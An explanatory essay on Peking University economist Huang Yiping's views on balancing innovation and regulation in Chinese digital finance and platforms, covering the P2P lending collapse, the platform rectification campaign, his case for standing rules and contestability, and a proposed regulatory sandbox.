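# Huang Yiping on balancing innovation and regulation in digital technology

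## Huang Yiping and the Chinese fintech experience

Huang Yiping is an economist at Peking University who works on the Chinese economy, financial policy and digital finance. Digital finance, or fintech, refers to payment, lending, investment and insurance services that banks or technology companies provide through digital technology. Huang also advises China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, as a member of its Monetary Policy Committee. He believes the authorities should let digital innovation go ahead while containing the risks to consumers and the financial system. His view draws on China's experience since 2004. Over that period, technology companies brought payment and credit to hundreds of millions of people, thousands of online lenders failed, and the government, after years of tolerance, began a campaign of enforcement.

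### Posts and powers

Huang began in agricultural economics. The World Economic Forum's biographical page, *Huang Yiping*, lists a first degree from Zhejiang Agricultural University, a doctorate from the Australian National University, an early job in rural policy at a State Council research centre, and later posts as a chief economist for Asia at Citigroup and Barclays. He is now dean of Peking University's National School of Development, which covers economics and public policy, and director of the university's Institute of Digital Finance. In April 2026 the Group of Thirty, a private body of senior central bankers, financiers and economists, invited him to join. He was dean as of 21 October 2026, according to the Securities Times' *黄益平：人民币国际化关键在于让境外主体“能持有”*, a report on a speech about the international use of the yuan.

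The Institute of Digital Finance has ties to Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay. In September 2026, the institute co-hosted a forum in Shanghai with Ant's research arm, where Huang gave a talk (Huang, 2026, *AI会对经济产生怎样的影响？*, "How will AI affect the economy?"). Much of the evidence on what Chinese fintech has achieved also comes from Ant's own records.

Huang has served on the Monetary Policy Committee twice. His first term ran from 2015 to June 2018, when the cabinet replaced all three academic members, as Caixin reported in *China Reshuffles PBOC Monetary Policy Panel* (2018). His second began in March 2024, and the news agency 香港中通社 still called him a member in June 2026, in *中國央行貨幣政策委員黃益平：今年仍有可能降息* (2026).

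Huang's seat on the Monetary Policy Committee carries less power than one on the US Federal Open Market Committee, whose members vote on interest rates. The People's Bank of China's *Monetary Policy Committee* page describes the Chinese committee as "a consultative body". The bank lists fourteen members, most of them officials, and the committee meets once a quarter. If more than two-thirds of those present back a proposal, it can become a recommendation, which the bank attaches when it sends decisions on the money supply, interest rates or the exchange rate to the State Council, China's cabinet. The State Council makes the final decision, as the South China Morning Post's *China’s central bank has named 2 new academic advisers, who are they?* noted at Huang's second appointment. Two months earlier, the government had revised the committee's rules to affirm the Communist Party's leadership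 over it, according to Central Banking's *China revises rules for PBoC’s monetary policy committee*.

All of this concerns monetary policy. A committee member cannot license a payment company, write a lending rule or fine a platform, so Huang's statements on digital regulation are an economist's advice and do not commit the central bank.

### Payment and credit without a bank branch

*中国的数字金融发展* (Huang and Huang, 2018), a survey of the field by Huang and his colleague Huang Zhuo, dates the start of Chinese digital finance to 2004, when Alipay opened its system of accounts. Alipay grew out of the e-commerce company Alibaba. Buyers and sellers who had never met needed a go-between to hold the money until the goods arrived, and no bank would join Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in building one, according to *Wait-and-See or Whack-a-Mole*, a legal study of Chinese fintech regulation by Xu, Taylor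 and Ren.

People in the industry usually count 2013 as the real first year of Chinese fintech. That June, Ant launched Yu'e Bao, a money-market fund that pools small sums and lends them out for short periods at market rates. Alipay users could move spare change into it from their phones and, from 2015, pay for things directly from it. Xu and colleagues report that by mid-2016 Ant was managing $96 billion for more than 295 million clients, or about $325 each. Fund managers had not previously competed for balances that small.

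Mobile payment spread just as fast. Over the six days of the 2016 Spring Festival, users of the messaging service WeChat sent each other about 32 billion digital "red packets", the traditional gifts of New Year money, while PayPal handled about 4.9 billion transactions in all of 2015. Guo Shuqing, then China's chief banking regulator, said in 2020 that digital payment had made basic financial services "generally available in all urban and rural areas", according to China Daily's *China's fintech innovation thrives in unusual year*.

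Credit was the harder problem because small firms and poor households are scattered across the country, borrow little at a time, and seldom have collateral or accounts to show. A bank therefore spends a lot to find each customer and a lot more to assess the risk. The government had been pushing lenders towards these customers since 2006, through small-loan companies and special departments inside banks, but Huang and Huang judged that much of this took great effort, achieved little, and could not cover its own costs. Online platforms reduced both the cost of finding customers and the cost of assessing them, because people were already shopping on Taobao (Alibaba's marketplace) or chatting on WeChat, and the data they left there could substitute for collateral and a credit record.

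Taobao merchants with access to the loans went on to sell more, complete more transactions and stock a wider range of goods, according to a 2017 working paper by Hau and colleagues cited in the survey. They used more than a hundred million of Ant's internal records and fuzzy regression discontinuity, which essentially compares applicants just on either side of a cut-off for getting credit, who should otherwise be much alike. In another paper in the survey, Xie and colleagues found that new firms were more common where digital finance was more developed, and that the link was stronger in less urbanised provinces and for the smallest firms. The Taobao study is better evidence of cause and effect, though it covers merchants on a single marketplace. Xie and colleagues relied on an index of digital financial inclusion that Huang's institute compiled with Ant. The national index rose from 40 in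 2011 to 220 in 2015, and the gap between regions narrowed.

Huang attributed this growth to the large demand that banks had left unmet, technology that helped with missing information about borrowers, and relatively lax regulation. Huang and Huang thought the laxity might be an important reason why China was, for the time being, ahead of other countries. Premier Li Keqiang later called this approach "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) in the 2017 government work report, and the phrase became the standard term for giving new businesses room to develop and intervening according to the risk. A State Council regulation in force since January 2020 requires agencies to write rules suited to each new kind of business, leave it room to develop while ensuring quality and safety, and neither simply ban it nor leave it unregulated.

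### The rise and collapse of P2P lending

The laxity did the most harm in peer-to-peer (P2P) lending, in which online platforms match individual lenders with individual borrowers. The first Chinese platform opened in 2006. Huang and Huang estimate that lending rose nearly a hundredfold, from 21.2 billion yuan in 2012 to 2.06 trillion in 2016, and that the cumulative total passed 6 trillion by the end of 2017. The Asset reported that Guo later counted 10,000 platforms over the life of the industry, with more than 5,000 open at the peak, and a yearly volume of about 3 trillion yuan. China Banking News' *Central Bank Says China Has Paid “Huge Price” for Online Financial Risk* puts the peak at over 7,000 platforms. In the United States, by contrast, two companies handled 98 per cent of such loans.

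A P2P platform is supposed to be an information intermediary that introduces lenders to borrowers for a fee, and the lender bears the loss if the borrower defaults. Many Chinese platforms worked differently, as Xu and colleagues describe. Some sold investment products or collected money before looking for borrowers, so savers' funds built up in the platform's own account. Under Chinese law that can amount to the crime of taking deposits illegally, and in July 2020 the Hangzhou police opened such a case against WeiDai, a listed company. Other platforms guaranteed the loans themselves, which meant they took on a bank's risk without a bank's capital. Some were Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money and collapse when new money stops coming in.

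China was late to regulate internet finance, as fintech was usually called there at the time. Ten ministries and commissions issued general guidance in July 2015, and a draft of specific rules for P2P platforms followed at the end of that year. In April 2016 the State Council began a nationwide clean-up. Taylor (2023) dates Beijing's shift from promotion to regulation to 2016. The premier's annual work reports, which first mentioned internet finance in 2014, also shifted from praise of innovation to warnings, according to *Understanding China's fintech sector*.

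The decisive rules, the Interim Measures of August 2016, defined P2P platforms as information intermediaries and barred them from lending or guaranteeing loans themselves. This created a problem for honest platforms. Savers had come to expect a guarantee and would not trust a platform without one, but a platform that hired an outside guarantee company depended on that company staying solvent and obeying the law. By the end of 2016, 2,474 platforms had already run into trouble. Some had closed, some had stopped letting investors withdraw money, and some had owners who had fled.

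In *China's Inclusive Finance in Digital Era*, Huang (2017) complained of companies that entered internet finance without data or without knowing how to analyse it. He wrote that some fields had no sensible entry requirements, which led to "constant chaos", while in others the authorities issued no new licences, which also distorted behaviour. He wanted one regulatory framework for digital and traditional finance because the two were merging, but doubted that regulators had the will or the staff to supervise thousands of small platforms as closely as they supervised banks. He also questioned how regulators divided their responsibilities. The central bank supervised payments and three separate commissions supervised lending, securities and insurance, yet a single platform might do all four, and its customers often could not tell where their money went. Huang leaned towards functional regulation,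 in which oversight depends on the activity rather than the type of company.

The two English versions of the article differ on entry requirements. In the August 2017 version, Huang says that any platform dealing in financial transactions should have to meet a standard, even if it is purely an information intermediary. In the July version, *China's Inclusive Finance in the Digital Era*, he is content with existing arrangements. The August wording is more likely to be right because it fits both his complaint about chaos and his example of investment banks, which are also information intermediaries but face stricter entry rules than most financial firms.

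In July 2018, Huang and Huang wrote more bluntly that unlicensed operation, unchecked growth and Ponzi schemes were quite common in online lending and automated investment advice, and that if this continued, bad firms might drive out good ones. They called it an open question whether China could keep its lead. They also cited a warning from two colleagues, Shen and Li, that most platforms could not quickly become pure information intermediaries, and that no single method of spreading the risk would be enough to absorb the losses then coming to light.

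The next two years bore out the warning. As of 2019, more than 5,400 platforms had collapsed or run into serious trouble, and by that October fewer than 600 were operating normally. In December 2019, Pan Gongsheng, then a deputy governor of the central bank and now its governor, said, "We have paid a huge price." The authorities continued the closures. China Banking News reported that 29 platforms remained at the end of June 2020, 15 at the end of August, 6 in mid-October, 3 at the start of November, and none by mid-November.

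After the platform closures, the industry's 50 million investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan (about 115 billion dollars) in August 2020, according to Caixin's *China’s 3-Year Crackdown Leaves Just 3 P2P Lenders Standing* (2020). That averages about 16,000 yuan each.

### The turn in policy

As the last P2P lenders were closing, regulators turned to Ant, the largest and most successful fintech company, which was about to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong and raise some 36 billion dollars. On 2 November 2020 the authorities published draft rules for online micro-loans that would require a lender to fund at least 30 per cent of any loan it made jointly with a bank. Ant arranged a huge volume of loans but kept only about 2 per cent of the credit on its own books. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. China Banking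 News reported that many analysts saw the draft rules as the decisive factor.

Five weeks later, Guo explained the official thinking to a fintech conference in Singapore, in the same speech where he praised the reach of mobile payment. This time he was worried about systemic risk, in which trouble in one firm or market spreads through the financial system. He said a few technology companies dominated small payments and had in effect become part of the country's financial infrastructure. Regulators would watch for fintech firms that were "too big to fail", according to Caixin's *Fintech Giants Could Pose ‘New Systemic Risks,’ Warns Banking Watchdog Chief* (2020). He also accused some companies of improperly collecting, using and selling personal data. Huang and Huang had raised part of this two years earlier, asking whether large digital finance firms were systemically important by nature,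 and how China's separate regulators could supervise a holding company that did every kind of financial business.

The special rectification campaign that followed extended well beyond finance to the whole platform economy, which includes businesses that use digital networks to match buyers and sellers or to carry content, such as e-commerce and ride-hailing companies. In December 2020 the competition authority began investigating Alibaba, and in April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan for pressing merchants to sell only on its marketplace. That month regulators also required Ant to reorganise as a financial holding company under central bank supervision, and summoned 13 other platform companies to correct their financial businesses.

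The government signalled the end of the campaign in stages. In 2022 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called for completing the rectification and moving to "normalised supervision", meaning routine oversight under standing rules. In December 2022 the Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting that sets economic policy for the coming year, promised to improve normalised supervision and to support platform companies in leading development, creating jobs and competing abroad. In July 2023 the financial regulators fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan and said that platform companies had by then corrected most of the serious problems in their financial businesses. In a May 2024 column, summarised on Caixin's *黄益平* page, Huang listed the rectification among the reasons China's digital economy was losing ground to the world leader.

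## The case for regulating while innovation proceeds

Huang agreed that China's digital companies needed tighter regulation, but objected to imposing it through campaigns. He explained his alternative most fully in a lecture on 30 December 2022 to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes laws between the legislature's annual sessions. The committee's chairman, Li Zhanshu, presided, according to Peking University's *Development and Governance of Digital Economy* (2023). Huang spoke as a professor because he was between his two terms on the Monetary Policy Committee.

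Huang argued in *Development and Governance of the Digital Economy* (2023), the text of the lecture, that the purpose of regulation is development and that clear rules improve companies' conduct more than campaigns do. He tied this to Xi Jinping's principle of pursuing development and regulation in parallel. Xi wants officials to be firm about both, regulating the industry as it develops and developing it within the rules.

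The principle is Xi's. In October 2021, in the middle of the rectification campaign, he told the Politburo to make the digital economy stronger, better and bigger, according to Xinhua's *推动我国数字经济健康发展* (2021). A defender of the campaign could therefore cite the principle as easily as Huang. Huang adds to it by putting development first, with regulation serving it, and by proposing laws, institutions and a test of monopoly.

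### The harms that justify intervention

Huang gave the legislators a long list of harms. Platforms had pressed merchants into exclusive agreements, and companies had often collected and used personal data illegally. Some leading platforms bought start-ups in their own line of business and shelved them to get rid of future competitors. Many delivery workers had poor conditions and little social insurance. Platforms also set the rules of markets in which they themselves traded.

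He also admitted that weak protection of personal rights had left companies a lot of room to innovate. Some of the growth he praised therefore depended on practices he wanted regulators to stop.

Risks in finance also spread quickly, Huang said at a fintech conference when regulators were tightening the rules on internet finance, according to Yicai Global's *Online Finance Sector to Enter Rectification and Adjustment Period*. He said loose supervision could let risks break out and threaten the whole industry, while too much supervision would wipe out many opportunities.

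Huang's comment on a draft rule in January 2022 shows how he would balance innovation and regulation. The People's Bank of China had proposed 34 measures on the online marketing and sale of financial products to address problems such as illegal marketing and misleading promotions. According to Peking University's *Balancing Act Needed for Fi-Tech Cooperation* (2022), Huang and Shen Yan, the deputy director of his institute, supported the aim but wanted more room for innovation where risks were under control. The draft would require banks and fund companies to get approval to work with internet platforms. Huang and Shen preferred a filing system, in which companies generally notify the regulator without waiting for permission. Platforms would have to meet basic qualifications, with further requirements for each type of business, and companies could test uncertain products in a regulatory sandbox.

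The qualifications are essential to this proposal. P2P lending had already shown the danger of letting companies enter finance without data or the skill to use it, and a filing system alone would let such companies in again.

Huang was less sure about lending by large technology companies. Banks usually lend against collateral such as property. When property prices fall, borrowers can offer less collateral, banks lend less, spending drops and prices fall further. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, called this the financial accelerator. Huang told the newspaper Southern Weekly that digital credit should in theory make finance more stable, because a lender that relies on data instead of collateral can weaken the cycle. Peking University's *Digital Finance Tells an Important China Story* (2023) summarises the interview.

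But these lenders rely heavily on borrowers' cash flow, and Huang warned that this might create a new source of instability. He did not explain how, but one possibility is that when sales fall across the economy, the lenders see it at once in their data and all cut credit together. Huang conceded that digital credit scoring predicts less well when the economy changes direction or suffers a sudden shock. He still thought it better than other methods because lenders use live data, update their models constantly and make short loans. Short loans protect lenders but also let them quickly stop lending to borrowers who may have no other source of credit.

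### Standing rules in place of campaigns

Huang launched a book by his platform economy research group at Peking University five months before the lecture. In his launch speech, *平台经济的创新、治理与繁荣* (2022), he said the tougher regulation since early 2021 had achieved some of its aims, but growth had slowed so much that countries such as India and Britain might overtake China. The group wanted less "campaign-style regulation" (运动式监管) and less "regulatory competition" (监管竞争) between agencies. In a commentary that May, he had argued that policy should strengthen platforms' capacity to innovate, according to Peking University's *Boosting, not Bashing, the Platform Economy* (2022).

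To show what was at stake, Huang cited his group's estimate in the lecture that the digital economy contributed 74.4 per cent of China's GDP growth from 2012 to 2018. The group counted the manufacture of computers and telecoms equipment, along with every industry that uses such technology intensively. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much growth China would lose by regulating platforms too harshly.

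The campaign opened with the slogan of preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital". As a first remedy, Huang wanted the government to define that phrase more precisely, for example as interfering in politics or influencing ideology, so that officials could not stretch it when carrying out the policy. In effect, he accepted a political limit on private companies and tried to keep ordinary business outside it.

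The government had also promised "traffic lights" to show where capital could and could not go. Huang thought this clear enough, but preferred a negative list, which sets out what is forbidden and allows everything else. He said this would fit better with international rules, which mattered to him because he wanted China to join the trans-Pacific trade pact CPTPP and other agreements on digital trade.

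He also asked for a Digital Economy Law. China already had at least seven relevant laws, including ones on consumer rights, e-commerce, monopoly and personal data. But not all of them were written with digital business in mind, and they did not always fit together. The new law would cover the whole digital economy and guide the other laws.

The central bank, the industry and transport ministries, the market regulator and the internet regulator all had some authority over platforms, and one company could answer to several. Huang proposed a single high-level body under the State Council to coordinate new policies and their enforcement, close gaps, remove duplication and stop agencies from issuing too many rules at once. The government had set up a joint conference of ministries in July 2022 but planned to convene it only once a year. Huang welcomed the conference and suggested looking into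 a more powerful arrangement.

### Three tiers of oversight

Under the common rules, Huang would divide the work into three tiers. Antitrust enforcement would try to restore competition when a market had failed. Economic regulation would keep markets working from day to day by ensuring fair competition and protecting consumers. Company compliance would bring each firm's operations into line with the law. He wanted regulators to use antitrust sparingly because it is a rigid tool, so most of the work would fall to the other two tiers.

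For economic regulation, Huang recommended a responsive approach. Regulators would talk to companies regularly, find problems early and settle them before they grew. Companies that disagreed could appeal. He also suggested extending the regulatory sandbox from finance to other digital businesses.

Compliance matters because platforms handle huge amounts of data with complicated algorithms, and no regulator can supervise all of it from outside. Jiang Xiaojuan, a member of the NPC Standing Committee who spoke at the same book launch, said that a platform may carry millions of merchants and products that change constantly, and that software already handles 99 per cent of the checks on goods and content. Jiang concluded that platforms must do most of the policing themselves, while the government checks that their internal systems work.

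The economists Liu Hang and Wu Hemao divide the job differently in *如何把握平台经济“常态化监管”的重点？*. They would use hard rules to protect consumer data and privacy, cooperation between regulators and platforms to improve market efficiency, and antitrust to keep competition fair. Their approach has an advantage for privacy because a company may profit from breaking the rules, which makes its own compliance department a weak safeguard.

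Algorithms would have their own three levels of control. Companies would first adopt ethics rules and manage their own compliance. They would then file their algorithms with the authorities so that regulators could see them. Finally, regulators or appointed third parties would audit the algorithms, either on a schedule or after a complaint from another business. The idea of audits came from Huang's research group. A central policy document on data, issued the same month, had mentioned reviewing algorithms without explaining how.

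The audits are the most important of the three, because a merchant who suspects unfair treatment has no way to check, and a filed description may not show how an algorithm behaves in practice. But auditors would need the company to give them technical access. They would also need skilled staff, and Huang had doubts about regulators' staffing as early as 2017.

### Contestability and the size of platforms

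Huang's longest argument is about how to recognise a monopoly. In his account, American antitrust officials looked mainly at market structure from 1890 until the 1980s, and regarded a concentrated market as a danger in itself. Since then they have looked at companies' behaviour, especially whether a dominant company raises prices for consumers.

The price test works badly for platforms because they serve several groups at once. An online marketplace needs both shoppers and merchants, and each group finds it more useful when the other is larger. The marketplace may therefore profit by charging shoppers nothing, or even subsidising them, and earning its money from merchants. This looks harmless on a price test, but shoppers may lose in the long run if the purpose is to drive out rivals and win a monopoly.

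Judging platforms by size would penalize them for the growth that makes them efficient. Building a platform costs a lot, but adding another user costs very little, so the average cost falls as the platform grows. Huang said at the book launch that a platform that stays small has failed, and that there can be no platform economy if the authorities split up every platform that grows.

Huang proposed contestability as the test instead, borrowing from the American economist William Baumol. Contestability is how easily a potential competitor can enter or leave a market. It depends largely on sunk costs, the money an entrant cannot recover if it fails. Where sunk costs are low, a company that overcharges will attract rivals, who can take some of its customers and leave if the profits disappear. This threat can restrain even a company with no current competitors. For platforms, Huang counted the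 costs of winning users, gathering data and obtaining licences as sunk costs.

Huang therefore preferred lowering barriers to entry over breaking up large platforms. If the barrier is a large platform's user base, regulators can require platforms to connect with one another, as telephone networks do, so that customers of a small network can reach everyone. If the barrier is data, regulators can let users take their data to a competitor or require platforms to share some of it. Huang accepted that large platforms would keep some advantages and thought they deserved a return on their investment.

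Ownership of portable data is also unclear, since a single purchase produces information about the buyer, the seller and the platform. Huang favoured the approach in the central policy document on data, which separates the right to hold data from the rights to process it and to sell products made from it.

Huang's main evidence that Chinese markets are contestable comes from e-commerce. The leading platform lost more than half its market share between 2013 and 2020, and he concluded that it had never held a dominant position. Zhang Weiying, a colleague at the National School of Development, identified it as Alibaba and gave the research team's figures, 92 per cent in 2013 and 42 per cent in 2020.

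The fall in Alibaba's market share shows that rivals could enter and grow, but Alibaba may still have had market power in 2013 and in the years it took them to catch up. A company can exploit merchants for years before competition stops it. In 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba for abusing a dominant position, which only a dominant company can do. The exclusive deals that led to the fine may also have slowed the fall in its share.

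A falling market share also does not prove that the new competitors are independent. In a November 2021 lecture, Huang pointed out that many competing platforms had the same super-platform as an investor and said the significance of this needed more study, according to Peking University's *12-Lecture Series on Platform Economy Begins* (2021). Platforms with a common investor may compete less than their market shares suggest.

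Huang's case also relies on companies moving into each other's industries, as when a video platform starts delivering food. He thought this happened more in China than in the United States, and that antitrust was therefore less urgent in China. But a company that can do this usually has a large user base already, so a few giants could compete this way in a market that is far from open. Huang had warned in early 2021 that newcomers might find it impossible to challenge established platforms with huge stores of data, according to Peking University's *Ensuring ‘Competability’ in Digital Economy* (2021).

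This gives some support to those who would act against size itself, a tradition named after the American judge Louis Brandeis and revived by the legal scholar Tim Wu. Size is easier to measure than contestability, and a regulator can act on it before the harm is done. Unlike data portability, break-ups and limits on ownership also deal directly with common investors. Huang has a good answer on economies of scale, but he gives none on common ownership in the lecture.

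Zhang disagreed with Huang and rejected antitrust law altogether. He recalled that when China's law took effect in 2008, the electrical retailers Suning and Gome looked like obvious targets, yet within a few years new competitors had left them struggling to survive. Zhang argued that entrepreneurs are the best protection against monopoly. But a dominant company can buy those entrepreneurs out, as Huang's example of shelved start-ups shows.

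### Objections to standing rules for everyone

Some experts in Europe and the United States would concentrate regulation on a few dominant platforms. Huang cited as an example the 2019 report by a British expert panel chaired by the economist Jason Furman. This approach makes sense because the largest companies can do the most harm, regulators have limited staff, and a start-up may struggle to pay for lawyers and compliance officers. Since those expenses raise the cost of entry, rules for every company could make markets less contestable.

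Huang replied that Western countries could focus on the giants because they already had mature everyday regulation for everyone else, while China was only starting to build it. The enormous damage done by thousands of fairly small P2P lending platforms supports his argument, though it supports strict rules for small lenders more than for small online shops. Huang and Shen's proposal to set financial marketing requirements by type of business would be one way to make that distinction.

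Supporters of the campaign argued that the harm was too urgent for regulators to wait. Caixin's *The Era of Close Platform Economy Supervision Has Arrived* (March 2021) called for decisive action because problems that had built up over several years were becoming acute. In *China Wakes Up to Need for Antitrust Regulation*, Ling (2021) argued that some platforms had used their dominance to compete unfairly at consumers' expense, and that the campaign aimed to correct such harms while preserving the benefits. Jiang also defended the regulators, arguing that Chinese platforms had grown for twenty years in the most permissive environment in the world, and that when an incident caused public alarm, the government sometimes had to control the worst of it first. However, Jiang warned against writing an extreme rule after every extreme case.

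This objection is serious because the decisive rules for P2P lending arrived only after years of very rapid growth. Huang answered partly that campaigns also do harm, and partly that regulators in regular contact with companies would spot trouble sooner. He did not explain what regulators should do when they miss it and no suitable rule exists. A standing law could allow emergency orders that expire after a fixed period, but he did not propose this in the lecture.

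Legal scholars worry instead about how much the "inclusive and prudent" formula leaves to officials. Liu Quan (2022), in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, supported the formula but warned that its flexibility creates uncertainty. A company may not know when tolerance will end, and an official can call almost any decision either inclusive or prudent. Liu wanted more open decision-making, formal trials, protection for honest mistakes by companies and officials, and stronger checks on regulators.

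Du Liqun, another Peking University economist, described in 2023 how lenient oversight had given way to firmer rules as abuses multiplied. Huang Rui, Chen Weizheng and Qiu Hong (2024), in *区块链赋能智慧规制*, described the pattern with an old Chinese complaint that an industry dies when it is regulated and descends into chaos when it is let go. Sun Jin and Cai Qianmeng (2023), in *公平竞争原则下数字平台治理的规则补正*, wanted to keep the formula but apply it more actively to protect fair competition.

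Huang's negative list and Digital Economy Law would answer much of Liu's objection, because companies could read in advance what the law forbids. The list and the law would help less with new products, which are the main reason for having a flexible policy. Officials would still decide how contestable a market was without a numerical threshold, and much of responsive regulation would take place in private conversations between regulators and companies. The right of appeal is therefore an important safeguard, but Huang did not say who would hear appeals or whether that body would be independent of the regulator.

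## Regulatory sandboxes: the proposed design and its limits

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new financial product on real customers for a limited time, while the regulator watches and relaxes some of the usual rules. It could handle products that no existing rule fits, which are a gap in Huang's case for standing rules. His institute proposed a design for a Chinese fintech sandbox in *中国金融科技监管沙盒机制设计研究* (2020). Huang was one of four team members, with Shen Yan, Gong Qiang and Li Cangshu. Shen drafted the text, so the arguments are the group's and not Huang's alone.

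The group wanted to break a cycle. Regulators loosen the rules, companies innovate to excess and disorder spreads. Regulators then tighten the rules, innovation stalls, and the pressure to loosen them returns. China had already gone through most of this cycle with P2P lending.

### How a sandbox works

The term "sandbox" comes from computer security, where it means an isolated space for running a suspicious program without damaging the rest of the machine. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how financial firms treat customers, proposed the first financial sandbox in 2015 and opened it in 2016. Han and Xu (2022), in *The Sandbox Approach to FinTech Regulation*, trace the idea to Mark Walport, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, who thought finance would benefit from an equivalent of clinical trials.

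A company applies with a test plan that covers how long the test will last, what could go wrong for customers, how to measure success and how to wind the product down. If the regulator accepts the plan, it can grant a restricted licence valid only for the test, waive a particular rule, or explain how a rule applies to the product. It can also issue a no-action letter, in which it promises not to take enforcement action while the company keeps to the agreed conditions. When the test ends, the regulator stops the product, extends the test or lets the product onto the market.

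The Peking University group counted 25 countries and regions with sandboxes in early 2020, where tests ran from three months to two years. Many schemes capped the possible damage. Taiwan limited the total sum at risk to 3.4 million dollars, Switzerland limited a company under test to a million francs in deposits, and the United States allowed a service up to 10,000 users.

### Telling honest innovators from frauds

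The group's theoretical case for a sandbox starts with the difficulty of judging a new business by its early results. Amazon made about 20 billion dollars in total profit from 1997 to 2018, more than half of it in 2018 alone. A regulator who closed unprofitable companies would have closed Amazon years earlier. New technology makes this judgement even harder, because even the companies that use it may not fully understand how it works.

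The group modeled this problem in three periods. In the first, a company announces a project, the regulator chooses between ordinary supervision and a sandbox, and investors put in one unit of money. In the second, the regulator reviews the project. If it closes the project, investors recover only part of their money. If it lets the project continue, the project succeeds or fails in the last period. A successful company repays its investors with interest and keeps the rest, while a failed project leaves both with nothing.

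Some companies in the model are honest and others are frauds that call themselves innovators to escape the rules. An honest company's project can be safe or risky. A safe project earns something by the middle period and will probably succeed, but pays modestly. A risky project earns nothing by the middle period and is more likely to fail, but pays so much when it succeeds that its expected return is higher.

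Under ordinary supervision, the regulator sees only whether a project has earned anything by the middle period. Safe honest projects have earned something by then, but risky honest projects and frauds have not, so the regulator cannot tell those two apart and closes both. This stops the frauds but also ends the most ambitious honest projects, which struggle to find investors in the first place. In a sandbox, the regulator judges each project on a mid-term report and can let it continue without early earnings.

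Whether this patience works depends on how risky the innovation is and what share of companies in the market are honest. The group took its results from a 2019 working paper by Gong and Wang Luying. When risk is low, ordinary supervision works well enough, though a sandbox does better under some conditions. When risk is high and most companies are honest, only a sandbox works. When risk is high and few companies are honest, neither method works, and the group concluded that the companies should leave the market.

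An example, with illustrative numbers that are not the group's own, shows why the share of honest companies matters so much. Suppose investors put 1 into each project and get back 0.6 if the regulator closes it. If it continues, an honest risky project pays 5 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1.5, while a fraud always pays nothing. If 80 per cent of the companies are honest, letting every project continue returns an average of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, which is more than both the 0.6 from closing them all and the 1 invested. If only 30 per cent are honest, the average falls to 0.45, and closing them all is better.

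In the second market, investors would still lose money even if the regulator caught every fraud at the mid-term review and recovered 0.6 from each, because the average would rise only to 0.87. Frauds do much of their damage before the review, so in a market like this the regulator has to keep them out from the start.

The group put P2P lending in this last category. Using large amounts of data to assess loans between strangers was a highly disruptive innovation, and low entry requirements had let in so many dishonest companies that neither ordinary supervision nor a sandbox was suitable. The group still credited online lending with helping small firms survive the first shock of Covid-19, and did not condemn it in general.

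This verdict is plausible, but the group reached it after thousands of platforms had failed. A regulator in 2012 would not have known how many were honest, and the group offers no way to estimate the share while an industry is still growing. The share also depends on policy, since P2P lending might have attracted fewer frauds if the authorities had set entry requirements earlier. The model also leaves out systemic risk, because it includes only losses to the investors and companies involved in each project.

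The group also modelled a feature of China's sandbox pilot, in which the authorities publish details of each proposed project and invite the public to report problems. If the regulator finds a report credible, the project cannot enter the sandbox. The public may wrongly condemn an honest company or trust a fraudulent one. A fraudulent company can encourage both errors by filing malicious complaints against its rivals and buying good reviews for itself, while an honest company worried about its reputation will do neither.

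A sandbox can work in a market with fewer honest companies if public reporting is good, but if the reporting is bad, it needs more of them than it would with no public reporting at all. The group therefore wanted regulators to make the decisions, with the public in a supporting role.

### The group's design for China

The group thought none of China's separate financial regulators had the expertise to test every kind of product. It modelled its proposal on Hong Kong, where the banking, securities and insurance regulators each run a sandbox. The State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee would coordinate the Chinese version, and the central bank would lead it. The central bank would also test payment products, the banking and insurance commission would test lending and insurance products, and the securities commission would test securities products.

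The process would have five steps:

1. The regulator publishes guidelines and opens a window for applications.
2. It announces the projects it has accepted, which begin testing and report to the regulator and the public.
3. It gives each project a mid-term evaluation, after which the company can adjust its business and the regulator can adjust its tools.
4. It decides whether the project may enter the market or must close.
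5. It keeps evaluating successful projects for a period after they leave, with penalties that can include removal from the market.

The last step deals with companies that behave well during the test and do as they please afterwards. Without it, a fraudulent company could easily use the sandbox to gain respectability.

Entry requirements would be strict, and only a few companies would take part at first, because the group thought the culture of credit in Chinese finance was weak. A committee of officials, industry experts and academics would examine each company's plan, its managers' experience and the likely use of the product. This fits the model well, because screening raises the share of honest companies in the sandbox even when fraud is widespread in the wider market.

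The group accepted that a new sandbox could begin with licensed financial institutions, but wanted it to admit unlicensed companies once regulators had some experience. Banks and other licensed institutions put stability first and have little reason to attempt very risky innovations, which are the ones that need a sandbox. The group found no foreign sandbox that admitted only licensed institutions.

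To protect customers, the regulator could require companies to test only on suitable people who understood the risks. It could also limit the number of participants and the total sum and frequency of transactions. Companies would prepare for extreme losses, set money aside and pay compensation in specified circumstances. A company that passed would receive a licence for the new business and come under ordinary supervision. One that failed would follow an exit plan agreed before the test began.

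The licence is the main attraction for a start-up, and it would also bring the company under permanent oversight. Many P2P platforms had grown large without ever coming under such oversight.

### The central bank's pilot

The People's Bank of China had already started a pilot in Beijing when the group published its report. The bank announced it on 5 December 2019 and named the first six projects on 14 January 2020, all from licensed institutions. The group called the pilot important progress but questioned its rules on entry and exit.

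Victor Ho, a partner at the law firm Allen & Overy, said in Asian Legal Business' *First in Fintech* that the Chinese regulator refused to compromise on requiring a licence for entry because it wanted the pilot to prevent risk as well as encourage innovation. The group later recommended letting technology companies enter without a licence and earn one by passing the test, which the pilot did not allow.

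The pilot grew quickly within these limits. The central bank extended it to Shanghai, Shenzhen and four other places in April 2020, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Central Bank to Test New Fintech in Shanghai Sandbox*. Caixin's *China to Trial 11 New Fintech Projects in ‘Regulatory Sandbox’* (2020) reported that the bank added 11 projects in Beijing that June. By January 2021 there were 80 projects in nine cities, and China Banking News found that banks were involved in 73 of them. By the end of September 2021 the total was close to 120, but only four had completed testing.

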